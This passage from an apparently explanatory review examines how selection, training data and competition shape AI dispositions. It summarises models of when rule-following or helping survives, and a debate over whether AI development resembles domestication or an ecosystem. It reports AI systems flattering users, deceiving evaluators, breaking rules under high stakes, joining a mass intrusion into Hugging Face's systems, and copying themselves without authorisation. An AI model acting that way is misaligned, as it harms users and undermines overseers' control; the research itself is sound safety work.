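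To count as niche construction, the new listings would also have to favour some AI agents over others. Frey and Ethayarajh didn't test this. The increase also appeared when Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen made the decisions, so the listings may have become easier for AI models in general to judge, with little effect on their relative fitness. Researchers could find out by giving several shopping agents the same tasks with old and new listings and checking whether a different agent performed best. They should score the agents on whether the buyer got a suitable product, since an agent may find a listing easy to judge and still choose badly.

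### Text that trains later models

AI output reaches later models when users post it on web pages that developers collect for pretraining, and when developers use one model to write training examples for another. People also write news stories, fiction and research about AI systems, and much of this text ends up in pretraining data too. The #keep4o campaign added tens of thousands of public posts about what a good assistant is like, which any developer with access could train on.

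Writing about AI can affect how a model trained on it behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models more misaligned. Extra documents about aligned AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The researchers chose which documents to add and how many, so the experiment didn't measure how much the usual mix of web writing about AI affects a commercial model.

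A model can pass on traits to another model trained on its output, even when the text has nothing to do with those traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. After they trained a "student" model on the numbers, it named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment could pass to a student in the same way, even after they filtered references to it out of the data. The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models, so this route looks more important within one developer's family of models than between rivals.

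The amount of public text an assistant contributes depends partly on how many people use it and how often they post its answers online. Suppose one assistant has 60% of all use and another has 40%, and users of the first are twice as likely to post its answers. The first will supply 75% of the two assistants' public text (1.2 ÷ 1.6). If later models learn from each assistant's text in proportion to its amount, they will pick up more of the first assistant's style than its share of use would suggest. A trait that makes people want to share an answer would therefore have an advantage, regardless of the answer's quality.

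Nobody has yet traced that whole process in commercial models. Developers filter and reweight their data, and post-training can override what a model picked up earlier. The experiments show only how text changes the models that learn from it, which is heredity. For niche construction, the text would also have to alter selection by changing which models people keep or copy.

### Personas that ask users to spread them

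Some users seem to have deliberately helped chatbot personas spread. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes searching through hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit, whose owners believed an assistant had "awakened" as a distinct being. Many of the personas wrote about spirals and recursion, and most cases involved GPT-4o. The users published manifestos and prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's assistants. Some also hoped future models would learn from the posts.

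Other reporting supports part of this account. The Wall Street Journal analysed 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online and found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional or otherworldly claims to users who seemed to believe them. The newspaper, as quoted by Platformer, also noticed frequent references to "codexes, spirals and sigils". But a shared vocabulary does not show that one persona descended from another, because copies of the same model may produce similar mystical language whenever users lead them in that direction.

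Like a chain letter, a prompt spreads more if its wording persuades readers to repost it, even if the persona it produces has no wish to survive. Lopez describes users editing prompts and sharing the results, which is a plausible case of variation and inheritance. But the evidence comes from public posts by people who were already convinced, and Lopez doesn't measure how often each prompt was copied or test whether it worked in a new account. Researchers could try published prompts on fresh assistants, along with equally mystical prompts that hadn't spread, and compare how often the resulting personas encouraged users to share the prompts.

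### How strong is the evidence?

The best-supported part of the test varies across the four channels. The table lists self-spreading personas under training data, although they can also spread directly through prompts.

| Channel | Does AI change the surroundings? | Does the change last? | Does it alter later selection? | Overall evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User attachment | Probably, though the role of GPT-4o's style is unclear | More than a year among campaigners | Yes, in one case: GPT-4o returned for about six months | Moderate |
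| User taste and judgement | Yes, in randomised experiments | Three to four weeks, with no later follow-up | Untested between assistants after long exposure | Moderate for the first part, weak for the whole loop |
| Training data | Yes: AI output and writing about AI enter the data | Potentially for many generations of models | Not shown; the experiments concern heredity | Strong for heredity, weak for selection |
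| Online environments | Possibly, on observational evidence | Years, on Etsy | Not measured | Weak |

User attachment ranks first because it is the only channel with evidence for all three parts, though that evidence comes from one model and one company. User taste ranks second because its experiments are better controlled than any of the GPT-4o evidence, and the missing step would take only a few weeks to test. The equivalent test for training data would require tracing text from one commercial model into the next and measuring which successors people used, and outside researchers rarely have the records to do that.

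## Mathematical models of when selection favours helping humans

Even complete records of commercial models would show only what selection has favoured so far. Predicting what it would favour under other conditions requires a model with explicit rules. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that selection favours AI systems over humans. *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, asked for a formal model to support this verbal argument.

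Two papers from November 2026 model when selection favours helping humans. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies agents whose task sometimes conflicts with a rule of conduct. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines when agents that help people will outgrow agents that don't. Both build on a model of animal behaviour from *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* (Brennan and Lo, 2012).

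### Copies that share one risk

Suppose an office assistant receives an urgent request for a confidential document. It can complete the task by sending the document or follow the rule by withholding it. Brennan and colleagues imagine a lineage of many copies of the assistant, all facing the same request. In each round, people reward one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies in the next round, and the others leave none.

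If people reward the task in 80% of rounds and good conduct in 20%, a single copy has the best chance of a reward if it always does the task. But a lineage whose copies all do the task dies out the first time people reward conduct, which happens after five rounds on average. If 80% of the copies do the task and 20% show good conduct, some survive every round. This lineage grows fastest in the long run, even though each copy earns a reward only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

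The table shows why, with m = 2 and five typical rounds, four rewarding the task and one rewarding conduct.

| Copies doing the task | Chance of a reward for each copy | Growth in a task round | Growth in a conduct round | Size after five rounds (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | × 1.0 | × 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | × 1.6 | × 0.4 | 2.62 |
| 90% | 74% | × 1.8 | × 0.2 | 2.10 |
| 100% | 80% | × 2.0 | × 0 | 0 |

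Growth multiplies from round to round, so one disastrous round can cancel several good ones. Gamblers who reinvest their winnings face the same problem, and they too do best in the long run by dividing their stake among the possible outcomes in proportion to each outcome's probability.

Let q be the share of rounds in which people reward the task, and f the share of copies that do it. Compared with the best mix, a lineage loses the following amount of growth per round:

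loss = q ln(q/f) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero only when f equals q. For q = 0.8 and f = 0.9, it is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.044. A lineage with a 90/10 mix therefore falls about 4% further behind the 80/20 lineage each round, and after 100 rounds it is about 1% as large.

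The strategy that does best over a short period can fail over a longer one. Brennan and Lo simulated animals that nest either in a valley, which floods when it rains, or on a plateau, where the young die in the sun. It was sunny 75% of the time. A population that always nested in the valley grew from 10 to almost 16 million in thirteen sunny generations, and then the first rain wiped it out. Another population, simulated with a separate sequence of weather, put three-quarters of its nests in the valley. It had 31,149 members after thirteen generations and 174 million after twenty-five.

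### Three policies for conflicts between task and rule

Nobody designing an agent knows the reward frequencies, so Brennan and colleagues compare three policies a designer might choose. They test these policies in 144 situations that differ in how much is at stake for the task and for the rule. In 60 of them, people never reward the task.

The task-only policy always does the task. It grows fastest in a sandbox, a test environment where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent finished. Among people, it would last an average of 1.6 rounds in these situations.

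The fixed policy weighs the two objectives:

P(task) = σ(θ_T u_T − θ_C u_C)

Here u_T and u_C are the stakes for the task and for conduct, θ_T and θ_C are weights that the designer sets in advance, and σ is again the logistic curve. Because the weights are fixed, high enough task stakes outweigh any conduct stakes. When the conduct stakes are 2.5, people never reward doing the task. An agent with the weights that lose the least growth (θ_T = 2.18 and θ_C = 2.98) still does it 0.5% of the time when the task stakes are 1, 29% when they are 3, and 97% when they are 5.

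The learned policy counts. If a situation has come up n times and people rewarded the task k times, then, starting from no opinion,

P(task) = (1 + k)/(2 + n)

After 100 encounters with a situation, 80 of which rewarded doing the task, the policy does the task with probability 81/102, or 79%. The formula does not include the stakes, so raising them does not make a violation more likely. After 20,000 rounds, or about 139 encounters with each situation, this policy lost 0.005 units of growth per round, compared with 0.074 for the best fixed policy. But it took about 1,260 rounds to overtake the fixed policy, and it does the task only half the time in a situation it has never encountered.

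The same counting rule can arise without any learning. If a population starts with equal numbers of lineages of every possible mix, and no lineage changes, selection shifts the population's average behaviour exactly as the formula describes. A researcher who saw only that average could not tell whether the agents had learned or the successful lineages had spread.

### How task-only training undoes earlier learning

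Brennan and colleagues call learning from human rewards socialization. Suppose an agent has met a situation 100 times and people rewarded conduct every time. It now breaks the rule in 1 of 102 cases, or about 1%. Its developer then trains it in a sandbox that rewards only the task. After n encounters there, the probability of breaking the rule is

(1 + n)/(102 + n)

The chance that a copy commits a violation reaches 11% after 12 encounters and 50% after 100, so reversing the agent's usual behaviour takes as many encounters as forming it did. But an evaluator who checks one copy at each encounter will probably see a violation within the first 12. With ten times as much socialization, a reversal takes 1,000 encounters, but the evaluator will probably see a violation within the first 37.

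Large deployments make a first violation even more likely. If 100 copies run at once and the evaluator checks them all, there is a 63% chance that at least one breaks the rule at the first encounter, before the sandbox has changed anything.

Protection against the sandbox also depends on the agent's memory. An agent that moves 10% of the way towards the latest outcome after each encounter will reverse within seven sandbox encounters, no matter how long people trained it.

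The researchers found a similar pattern in small neural networks trained to predict which action people would reward. A network that kept retraining on its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after about 21 sandbox encounters per situation. Networks that trained only on the newest example broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four encounters per situation.

Networks that learned by reinforcement from their own rewards settled on whichever action people rewarded more often in each situation. This is best for a single copy, but a lineage does best with a mix of actions. The 80/20 result describes which lineages would survive if people repeatedly copied and discarded them under the model's rules. Developers train many commercial agents with reinforcement learning, so the result is a poor guide to what training alone will produce.

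### When a fixed prohibition does better

A designer can also rule an action out completely. Brennan and colleagues model this as a starting belief so strong that no experience can change it. Over 139 encounters with a situation in which people never reward the task, a learner that starts with no opinion takes the action 4.5 times on average. One that starts with a belief worth 10,000 observations takes it 0.014 times on average, and an agent prohibited from taking it never does.

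The small remaining risk matters when one violation can end a whole deployment, for instance if a regulator halts it. One hundred copies of the learner with the strong belief have only a 25% chance of getting through those 139 encounters without a violation.

But suppose the designer is wrong and people want the task done in 5% of cases. A lineage with the prohibition dies out after 20 encounters on average (1 ÷ 0.05). A deployment of 100 copies that starts with no opinion survives all 139 encounters 92% of the time, compared with 0.1% for one that starts with the strong belief. So a prohibition does better when a violation would be ruinous and the designer is sure that people never want the action.

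The model exaggerates the danger of a mistaken prohibition because it assumes that a copy that refuses a wanted task leaves no further copies. If such a copy instead left half as many as one that did the task, while copies that did an unwanted task still left none, always refusing would be the best policy whenever people wanted the task no more than half the time. Many real prohibitions are probably closer to this case, since a customer who gets one unnecessary refusal can keep using the product for everything else.

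### Why helping everyone is not enough

That model takes people's judgements as given, and its agents do nothing to change people's circumstances. In Lo and Zhao's model, the populations of people and agents affect each other. An agent earns resources, such as revenue, and can either spend them all on copying itself or give up a share c to provide a service to people, such as maintaining infrastructure. Lo and Zhao call the second behaviour "aligned", but "helping" is a simpler name, since the definition covers only what an agent does and not what it aims at.

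Selection can work against helping even when it makes people better off. Suppose two lineages are equally common, and one spends 5% of its resources on a service that makes the whole economy richer. Every lineage then gains 20% more customers. The helpful lineage grows by a factor of 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14 and the other by 1.2, so the helpful one falls from 50% of the population to 48.7%. It would have fallen to the same share if the service had benefited nobody.

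For selection to favour helping, people have to direct their support to the agents that helped them. Lo and Zhao describe this targeting with three symbols:

- s is the accuracy of targeting. People support a helpful agent with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s is 0.5 if they choose at random and 1 if they never make a mistake.
- r = 2s − 1 is the difference between those two probabilities.
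- B is the size of the reward, as a share of the copies an agent would normally produce.

A helpful agent gains rB more in rewards than an unhelpful one, on average, and pays c. If

rB ≥ c

the rewards cover the cost, and selection favours agents that always help. Suppose helping costs 10% of an agent's resources. If people target with 90% accuracy, r is 0.8 and the reward must be at least 12.5%. With 60% accuracy, r is 0.2 and the reward must be at least 50%. If people choose at random, no reward is large enough.

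The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, which explains why animals help their relatives. In Hamilton's rule, r is relatedness, which measures how likely the benefit is to reach animals that carry the same genes. Here, r measures how reliably the benefit reaches agents that help.

### Protection after shared failures

Selection can favour some helping even if, on balance, helping slows a lineage's growth in ordinary times. All copies in a lineage may share the same weights and servers, so one failure can disable them together. If people then restore the helpful copies first, the faster recovery can make up for the slower growth.

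Let p be the chance of a shared failure in one cycle of training and release. After a failure, each copy leaves h_A copies through its own capacity for repair, plus h_H more if people restore it. In an ordinary cycle, an agent that spends everything on growth leaves m copies. With no ordinary rewards (B = 0), the average numbers are

| | After a shared failure | In an ordinary cycle |
|---|---|---|
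| Helpful agent | s × h_H + h_A | m(1 − c) |
| Agent that spends everything on growth | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A | m |

If s is above 0.5, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run helps in this share of cases:

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

A result below 0 means it never helps, and a result above 1 means it always does. The first part is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the protection that unhelpful agents receive by mistake, and the third subtracts the protection agents can provide for themselves.

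With a 2% chance of failure and a cost of 10%, the formula gives the following results.

| Accuracy of targeting (s) | Self-repair relative to human repair (h_A/h_H) | Share of helping that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 14.6% |
| 90% | 0 | 7.8% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 1.6% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0 |

Selection favours helping in only one case in five, even with perfect targeting and complete dependence on people. Restoration after failures is therefore a weak substitute for ordinary rewards unless failures are frequent or helping takes few resources.

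### How the advantage disappears

Agents may become better at repairing themselves. If a lineage can put resources into self-repair, the outcome depends on how much protection each unit provides. With 95% accuracy, c = 10% and h_H = 1, helping humans yields 9 units of protection per unit of resources (r × h_H ÷ c). If self-repair yields more than 9, selection replaces all of the helping with self-repair, and people no longer benefit from the lineage's efforts to protect itself.

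Growth in the number of agents can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can restore only a fixed total, targeting is perfect, and self-repair starts at 5% of human repair. Selection then favours helping in 15% of cases. If the number of agents doubles, each gets half as much human support and the figure falls to 10%. It reaches zero when the number of agents is slightly more than four times the original. The loss is permanent if their number can keep growing without human support. Dilution applies to scarce resources, such as servers and engineers' time, but a software patch can repair every copy at once. Lo and Zhao assume this kind of repair in another version of their model.

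Free-riding could undermine targeting. Checking which agents helped takes effort, but people who don't check may benefit just as much from helpful agents. If so, those who check do worse than those who don't, and checking dies out. With the figures in the table and no self-repair, selection would not favour any helping unless more than 71% of people targeted perfectly, assuming the rest chose at random.

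If people who check keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only if it is common enough at the start, much like flattery in the earlier model. Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited human trait that spreads through differences in birth and survival. That process seems far too slow for this problem, since a company can cut its evaluation budget within a year. But the argument doesn't depend on human reproduction, because companies have the same incentive to let someone else pay for evaluation.

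### Some help may be too little

The share of helping that is best for an AI lineage may not be enough for people. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity raises human population growth, that other AI activity lowers it, and that both effects become stronger as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If there is no limit to that influence, people need a share of helping greater than

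harm/(harm + benefit)

where harm and benefit are the effects of equal amounts of the two kinds of activity. If the benefit is twice the harm, at least a third of AI activity must be helpful. In the dilution example, selection favoured 15% at the start. The human population would then eventually shrink towards zero, provided the agents could outgrow it without human repair.

If the agents cannot repair themselves at all, the human population in the model may suffer large losses but doesn't fall to zero. As it shrinks, people restore fewer agents after each failure, so the number of agents also falls and they do less harm.

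Chance can decide the outcome when human repair grows with the human population. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, and in 52% of them the share of helping passed the necessary level within ten human generations. In one run, five early failures slowed the agents' growth and gave people time to build their capacity for repair. In another, only one early failure occurred, and the human population declined.

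A further test used 400,000 random combinations of parameters, with no self-repair. Selection favoured enough helping in 2.4% of them when people provided only restoration, and in 36.4% when they added an ordinary reward of 20%. The parameter ranges were illustrative, so these percentages are not probabilities of human survival, but the comparison suggests that ordinary rewards matter more than restoration after failures.

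The bleakest results depend on the assumption that agents harm people whenever they aren't providing the costly service. But an agent that spends everything on its own growth still has to earn revenue, and its customers may benefit from what they buy. If ordinary commercial work did no harm on balance, the necessary share of helping would be zero. The model's predictions of human decline would then no longer hold, though its account of what selection favours would be unaffected.

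### Do the assumptions fit real agents?

Some risks affect every copy at once, as with OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o and the Pentagon's order to remove Anthropic's products. But customers make many judgements individually, such as whether to keep an assistant. In the 80/20 example, if all copies have the same outcome in half of the rounds, the best proportion of copies doing the task rises to 88%. If this happens in one round in ten, the best proportion is 97%, and if it never happens, a lineage does best by always doing the task.

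The assumption that unrewarded copies leave no offspring is also fragile. Brennan and colleagues show that if copies that break a rule keep 10% of their usual offspring, the best share doing the task is 89%. If they keep 20% or more, the task-only lineage wins. But if copies that refuse a wanted task keep half of their offspring, the best share falls to 60%. The general lesson that shared risks can favour a mixture is sounder than the advice to match the reward frequencies.

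Both models also require copies to act independently, so that some help or follow the rule while others don't. If all copies of a lineage act together, the lineage can't spread its risk. In the insurance example with perfect targeting, self-repair worth 0.6% of human repair is then enough to eliminate helping, compared with about 20% when copies act independently. Real agents may fall in between. Brennan and colleagues describe a 2026 security test at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. The agents did not all behave alike, but they were not acting independently either, because they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

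Heritable behaviour is a stronger assumption for AI systems than for animals. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models systems that design their own successors, which may have little in common with them. Average fitness in his model need not rise and can fall towards zero. But it reaches the highest attainable level if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. A helpful disposition would similarly need some way to survive redesign, but the inherited traits described in earlier sections are mostly licences, prompts and simple preferences.

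A single measure of helpfulness is also a problem because people may reward the appearance of help. Harris finds that if deceiving evaluators adds to a system's fitness, selection favours deception along with real capability. In Lo and Zhao's model, severe penalties can have a similar effect if evaluators make mistakes. Faster improvement doesn't solve this. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows that agents that try out more variants of themselves reach a mistaken target sooner. If an evaluator rewarded the task 90% of the time when users did so only 80% of the time, the agents would approach a 90/10 mix and keep losing 0.044 units of growth per round.

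The above-average ratings from Claude users who had adopted false beliefs suggest that targeting could even be worse than random. Lo and Zhao assume that s is at least 0.5, but when people systematically prefer an agent that harms them, s is below 0.5 and r is negative. Larger rewards would then strengthen selection against helpful agents.

### What researchers could measure now

Researchers could test several parts of the two models on existing systems, while others require private records or events that nobody has counted.

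| Quantity | How to measure it | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of higher stakes on rule-breaking | Raise the value of the task and keep the rule the same | Yes |
| Resistance to task-only training | Train an open-weight model on human judgements, then on an automated score, and count violations | Yes |
| Independence of copies | Put many copies in the same situation and compare their actions | Yes |
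| Cost of helping (c) | Compare the use of a more and a less helpful version in an A/B test | By developers |
| Consequences of a violation or refusal | Check how often operators keep an agent afterwards | With operators' records |
| Accuracy of targeting (s) | Compare which agents people kept with independent evidence of which ones benefited them | In part |
| Chance of a shared failure (p) | Count failures that disabled every copy of a model | No suitable record exists |
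| Effect of AI on human population growth | No accepted method | No |

Brennan and colleagues propose the first two tests as one experiment on an open-weight language model. They would also reverse the order of training, to see how much human feedback it takes to undo habits learned in a sandbox.

Targeting, r, may be the most useful quantity to measure next, because its sign determines whether rewards can favour helping. Suppose researchers followed 200 agents and found, from evidence other than users' ratings, that 100 had benefited their users. If operators renewed 60 of those 100 and 40 of the other 100, the estimate of r would be 0.2, the difference between the two renewal rates. Renewal would then have to be worth at least five times the cost of helping for selection to favour agents that always help. If operators renewed more of the agents that had not benefited their users, r would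 be negative, and no increase in the value of renewal would make selection favour helping.

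## Do developers or ecosystems set an AI's dispositions?

Renewing the agents that helped people can improve later agents only if it affects what developers build and copy next. Hendrycks expects competition to influence those choices so strongly that the designers' original intentions soon become irrelevant. His critics reply that developers still decide which systems to build and release, much as breeders decide which dogs to mate.

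### Competition and selfish behaviour

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that competition may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development. He illustrates the first claim with male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long. For the second, he imagines companies that check their agents' work carefully at first, stop checking after months without errors, and then hand over broader decisions. Companies that hold back lose to their competitors. He argues that a few developers who build altruistic systems can't stop selfish behaviour from spreading, because less altruistic systems will outcompete theirs.

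His main reason for expecting selfish agents to win is that firm rules limit an agent's options. An agent that never breaks the law can lose out to one that breaks it whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected fine. Suppose an offence would earn a business an extra $1,000, the authorities catch 5% of offenders, and the fine is $10,000. The expected fine is $500, so the calculating agent breaks the law and ends up $500 ahead on average. If the fine were $30,000, the expected fine would be $1,500, so the agent would comply and do as well as the law-abiding one. It never does worse on average, provided it judges the odds correctly.

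That advantage disappears if operators can tell the two agents apart and will pay at least $500 more for the law-abiding one on such a job. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on how accurately people direct their support, and helping depends on the same thing in Lo and Zhao's model.

The answer also depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks uses the word for behaviour that helps a system spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. By that definition, an assistant is selfish if its flattery harms users but keeps them coming back. His critics usually use the word more narrowly, for an agent that has its own survival as a goal, and evidence that an assistant is selfish in Hendrycks's sense is not evidence that it has that goal.

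### AI development as domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions but argue that these are minimum conditions and don't determine which traits will spread. They borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that populations can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. The table applies four of these dimensions to AI agents, with some examples from earlier sections.

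| Dimension | Typical Darwinian population | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Small, undirected changes | Deliberate redesign, often in large steps, as well as small rewordings of prompts |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From a parent model, but also from rivals' ideas and data |
| Reasons for success | Mostly the organism's own features | Its features, but also contract terms or being the default |
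| Selector | None with a purpose | Developers, buyers and users, who have purposes but limited information |

Purposeful selection matters most to Boudry and Friederich's argument. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. People often killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Variation, heredity and differences in fitness were all present, but selection favoured the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI systems domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. They don't equate domesticated with safe, since some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness and an army could do the same with AI systems.

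Boudry and Friederich think competition between companies does not undo this control. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and they note that the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Passengers' preferences, regulation and liability have made flying safer. But aviation is a favourable case because everyone recognises a crash. An assistant may persuade a user of something false and still get a thumbs-up, as happened with many of Claude's users.

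Boudry and Friederich also point out that AI lineages are tangled because companies borrow from their rivals, and open-source models make borrowing even easier. They argue that the more companies borrow, the less natural selection explains. Borrowing does make descent harder to trace, but traits can still spread. Bacteria can pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated bacteria, which helps resistance spread. Similarly, if rivals copied a successful assistant's flattering style, most assistants could end up flattering users even though no single lineage dominated the market.

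Borrowing can also give developers more control, because they can take one trait without another. A company could adopt a rival's method of teaching a model to code without adopting the rival model's tendency to flatter users. OpenAI did not have that option when it chose among finished versions of GPT-4o.

The domestication argument is a persuasive reply to the claim that competition must produce agents bent on survival. It helps less in deciding who set a particular disposition, because a breeder can control reproduction without choosing every resulting trait. Pilgrim and colleagues controlled all the copying in their token market, so their agents were domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's standard, but wrong answers still spread. Darwin described a similar effect in farm animals, which he called unconscious selection. People who keep their favourite animals can change a breed without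 meaning to.

### Many breeders, or no breeder

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed this question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The abstract of their paper, *Evolvable AI*, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control copying. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. The authors warn that selfish replication in the ecosystem scenario reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

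In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses one example of selection by an ecosystem and one of selection by developers. Tierra is a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody gives the programs a goal, and parasites evolve among them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a newer system, picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Müller and his co-authors think such techniques bring AI closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents the system picks to modify.

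Commercial AI falls between these examples. Müller and his co-authors object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which copies spread. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that breeding doesn't require central control, since thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced the traditional crops and breeds. He adds that varied preferences should make AI systems less likely to all converge on one type.

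Markets produce varied assistants only as far as users' preferences vary. If one group wants bluntness and another wants reassurance, a market can supply both. But if most people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, millions of separate choices will push towards agreement. The preference data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined fall between these cases, with a strong preference for agreement in some groups and almost none in others. Boudry is right that this selection is not blind in the way Tierra's is, but a developer trying to sell a candid assistant may find the pressure just as hard to resist.

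Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems needs measurable criteria. They propose checking five properties:

- whether an agent can create copies or new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
- whether it has ways to vary, such as rewriting or merging
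- whether rewards, markets or attempts to evade control favour some variants
- whether it can act through browsers, cloud services, robots or other outside systems

The bookseller's OpenClaw agent from the earlier example has most of these to some degree. Its files persist, it can edit them, it sends emails, and its owner may keep or drop it. It does not copy itself, so its owner still controls reproduction. Unlike a single label such as "domesticated", a checklist like this would show which part of the owner's control is missing.

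### Traits that breeders cannot see

In *Domesticated, not feral* (2026), a letter to PNAS, Boudry called the April paper's assessment of how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that breeding can go wrong even under human control. They also argued that evaluation of complex systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that evaluators judge a system by what it does, and that this limits their ability to find rare catastrophic failures.

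Suppose model A fails catastrophically in one task in a million and model B in one in 100,000. A company tests each on 10,000 tasks. A has a 99% chance of completing the test without a catastrophic failure and B has a 90% chance, so the test will probably not distinguish them. If B is slightly better at ordinary work, the company will release B. Over 100 million tasks, B will fail catastrophically about 1,000 times, compared with about 100 for A. The company would need to test B on about 300,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

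If rare failures are unrelated to skill, choosing the more skilful model can raise or lower the failure rate. The danger is greater if the two are correlated. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the press release for the April paper, contrasts AI with domesticated animals and plants. People bred those for traits that did not affect human control over their reproduction, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may help the systems escape control.

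Boudry points out that chess programs now far outplay people but are no harder to control. This refutes the idea that any increase in ability must weaken control. But chess programs can't send messages or run code on other computers, so they offer little evidence about agents that do both.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that AIs will probably be evaluated by their observable behavior, but argues that nearly all breeding worked this way until recently, since people bred dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics. Boudry and Friederich's paper gives a less comforting example, in which domesticated crops, including varieties of potato, sometimes became poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated. Breeders could discover this after a few people fell ill and stop planting the variety. A developer can also withdraw a model from its own service, but the model may have run millions of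 tasks by then.

In the same exchange, Boudry says that misleading wing patterns help a moth leave more offspring, while a language model's future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. He argues that apparent deception in models mostly continues patterns in human writing. He may be right about the models' motives, but behaviour that misleads users can still affect a model's spread. Users' approval helped a flattering version of GPT-4o win its A/B test and reach release, so selection favoured a misleading trait without the model having any goal of self-preservation.

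Boudry and Friederich argue that an agent that hides its selfishness to survive selection must already be selfish, so the deception doesn't explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would require the trait to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. The flattery in GPT-4o doesn't meet that standard, because within days OpenAI reversed the update that caused it.

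Müller and colleagues consider the threat close because AI systems in some experiments have already copied themselves, either without explicit prompting or by exploiting flaws in other computers without authorisation. They acknowledge that this is not yet a result of evolution. Copying is only one requirement of an ecosystem scenario. The copies would also have to persist, vary and spread at different rates outside human control. Both sides agree that such a population would be dangerous and that governments should restrict self-replicating agents, but they disagree about how near it is. All the evidence in earlier sections involves people choosing, rating or copying agents, and none of it comes from such a population.

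### Aligned agents in a changing environment

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that even if a model has exactly the dispositions its developer intended, the results may be bad, because people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it. They imagine competing booking agents that make phantom reservations to guarantee their users a table.

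Agents can leave everyone worse off even when each does what its user wants. If two restaurants have 20 tables each, and agents book a table at both for each of 20 parties, both restaurants look full, but half of the 40 tables stay empty and a 21st party can't book. If the restaurants respond by accepting 40 bookings each and the agents then stop double-booking, 80 parties can arrive for 40 tables.

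Trivedi and colleagues put this in the notation of reinforcement learning. Training usually assumes that the chance of reaching a new state s′ depends only on the current state s and the agent's action a:

P(s′ | s, a)

After release, other people and systems respond to the agent's whole policy π, its rule for choosing actions, so the chance becomes

P_π(s′ | s, a)

As in Lewontin's second pair of equations, the environment changes in response to the agent. Trivedi and colleagues call the resulting difference in performance the train-test-deploy gap. They expect the gap to widen as agents become more capable, because an agent that exploits a pattern more aggressively gives others a stronger reason to change that pattern.

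Großmann (2026) similarly concludes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment "does not compose", so aligned agents can form a harmful group. In one study Großmann cites, researchers built organisations of agents from models trained to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. The organisations met business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies cited on this point establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand.

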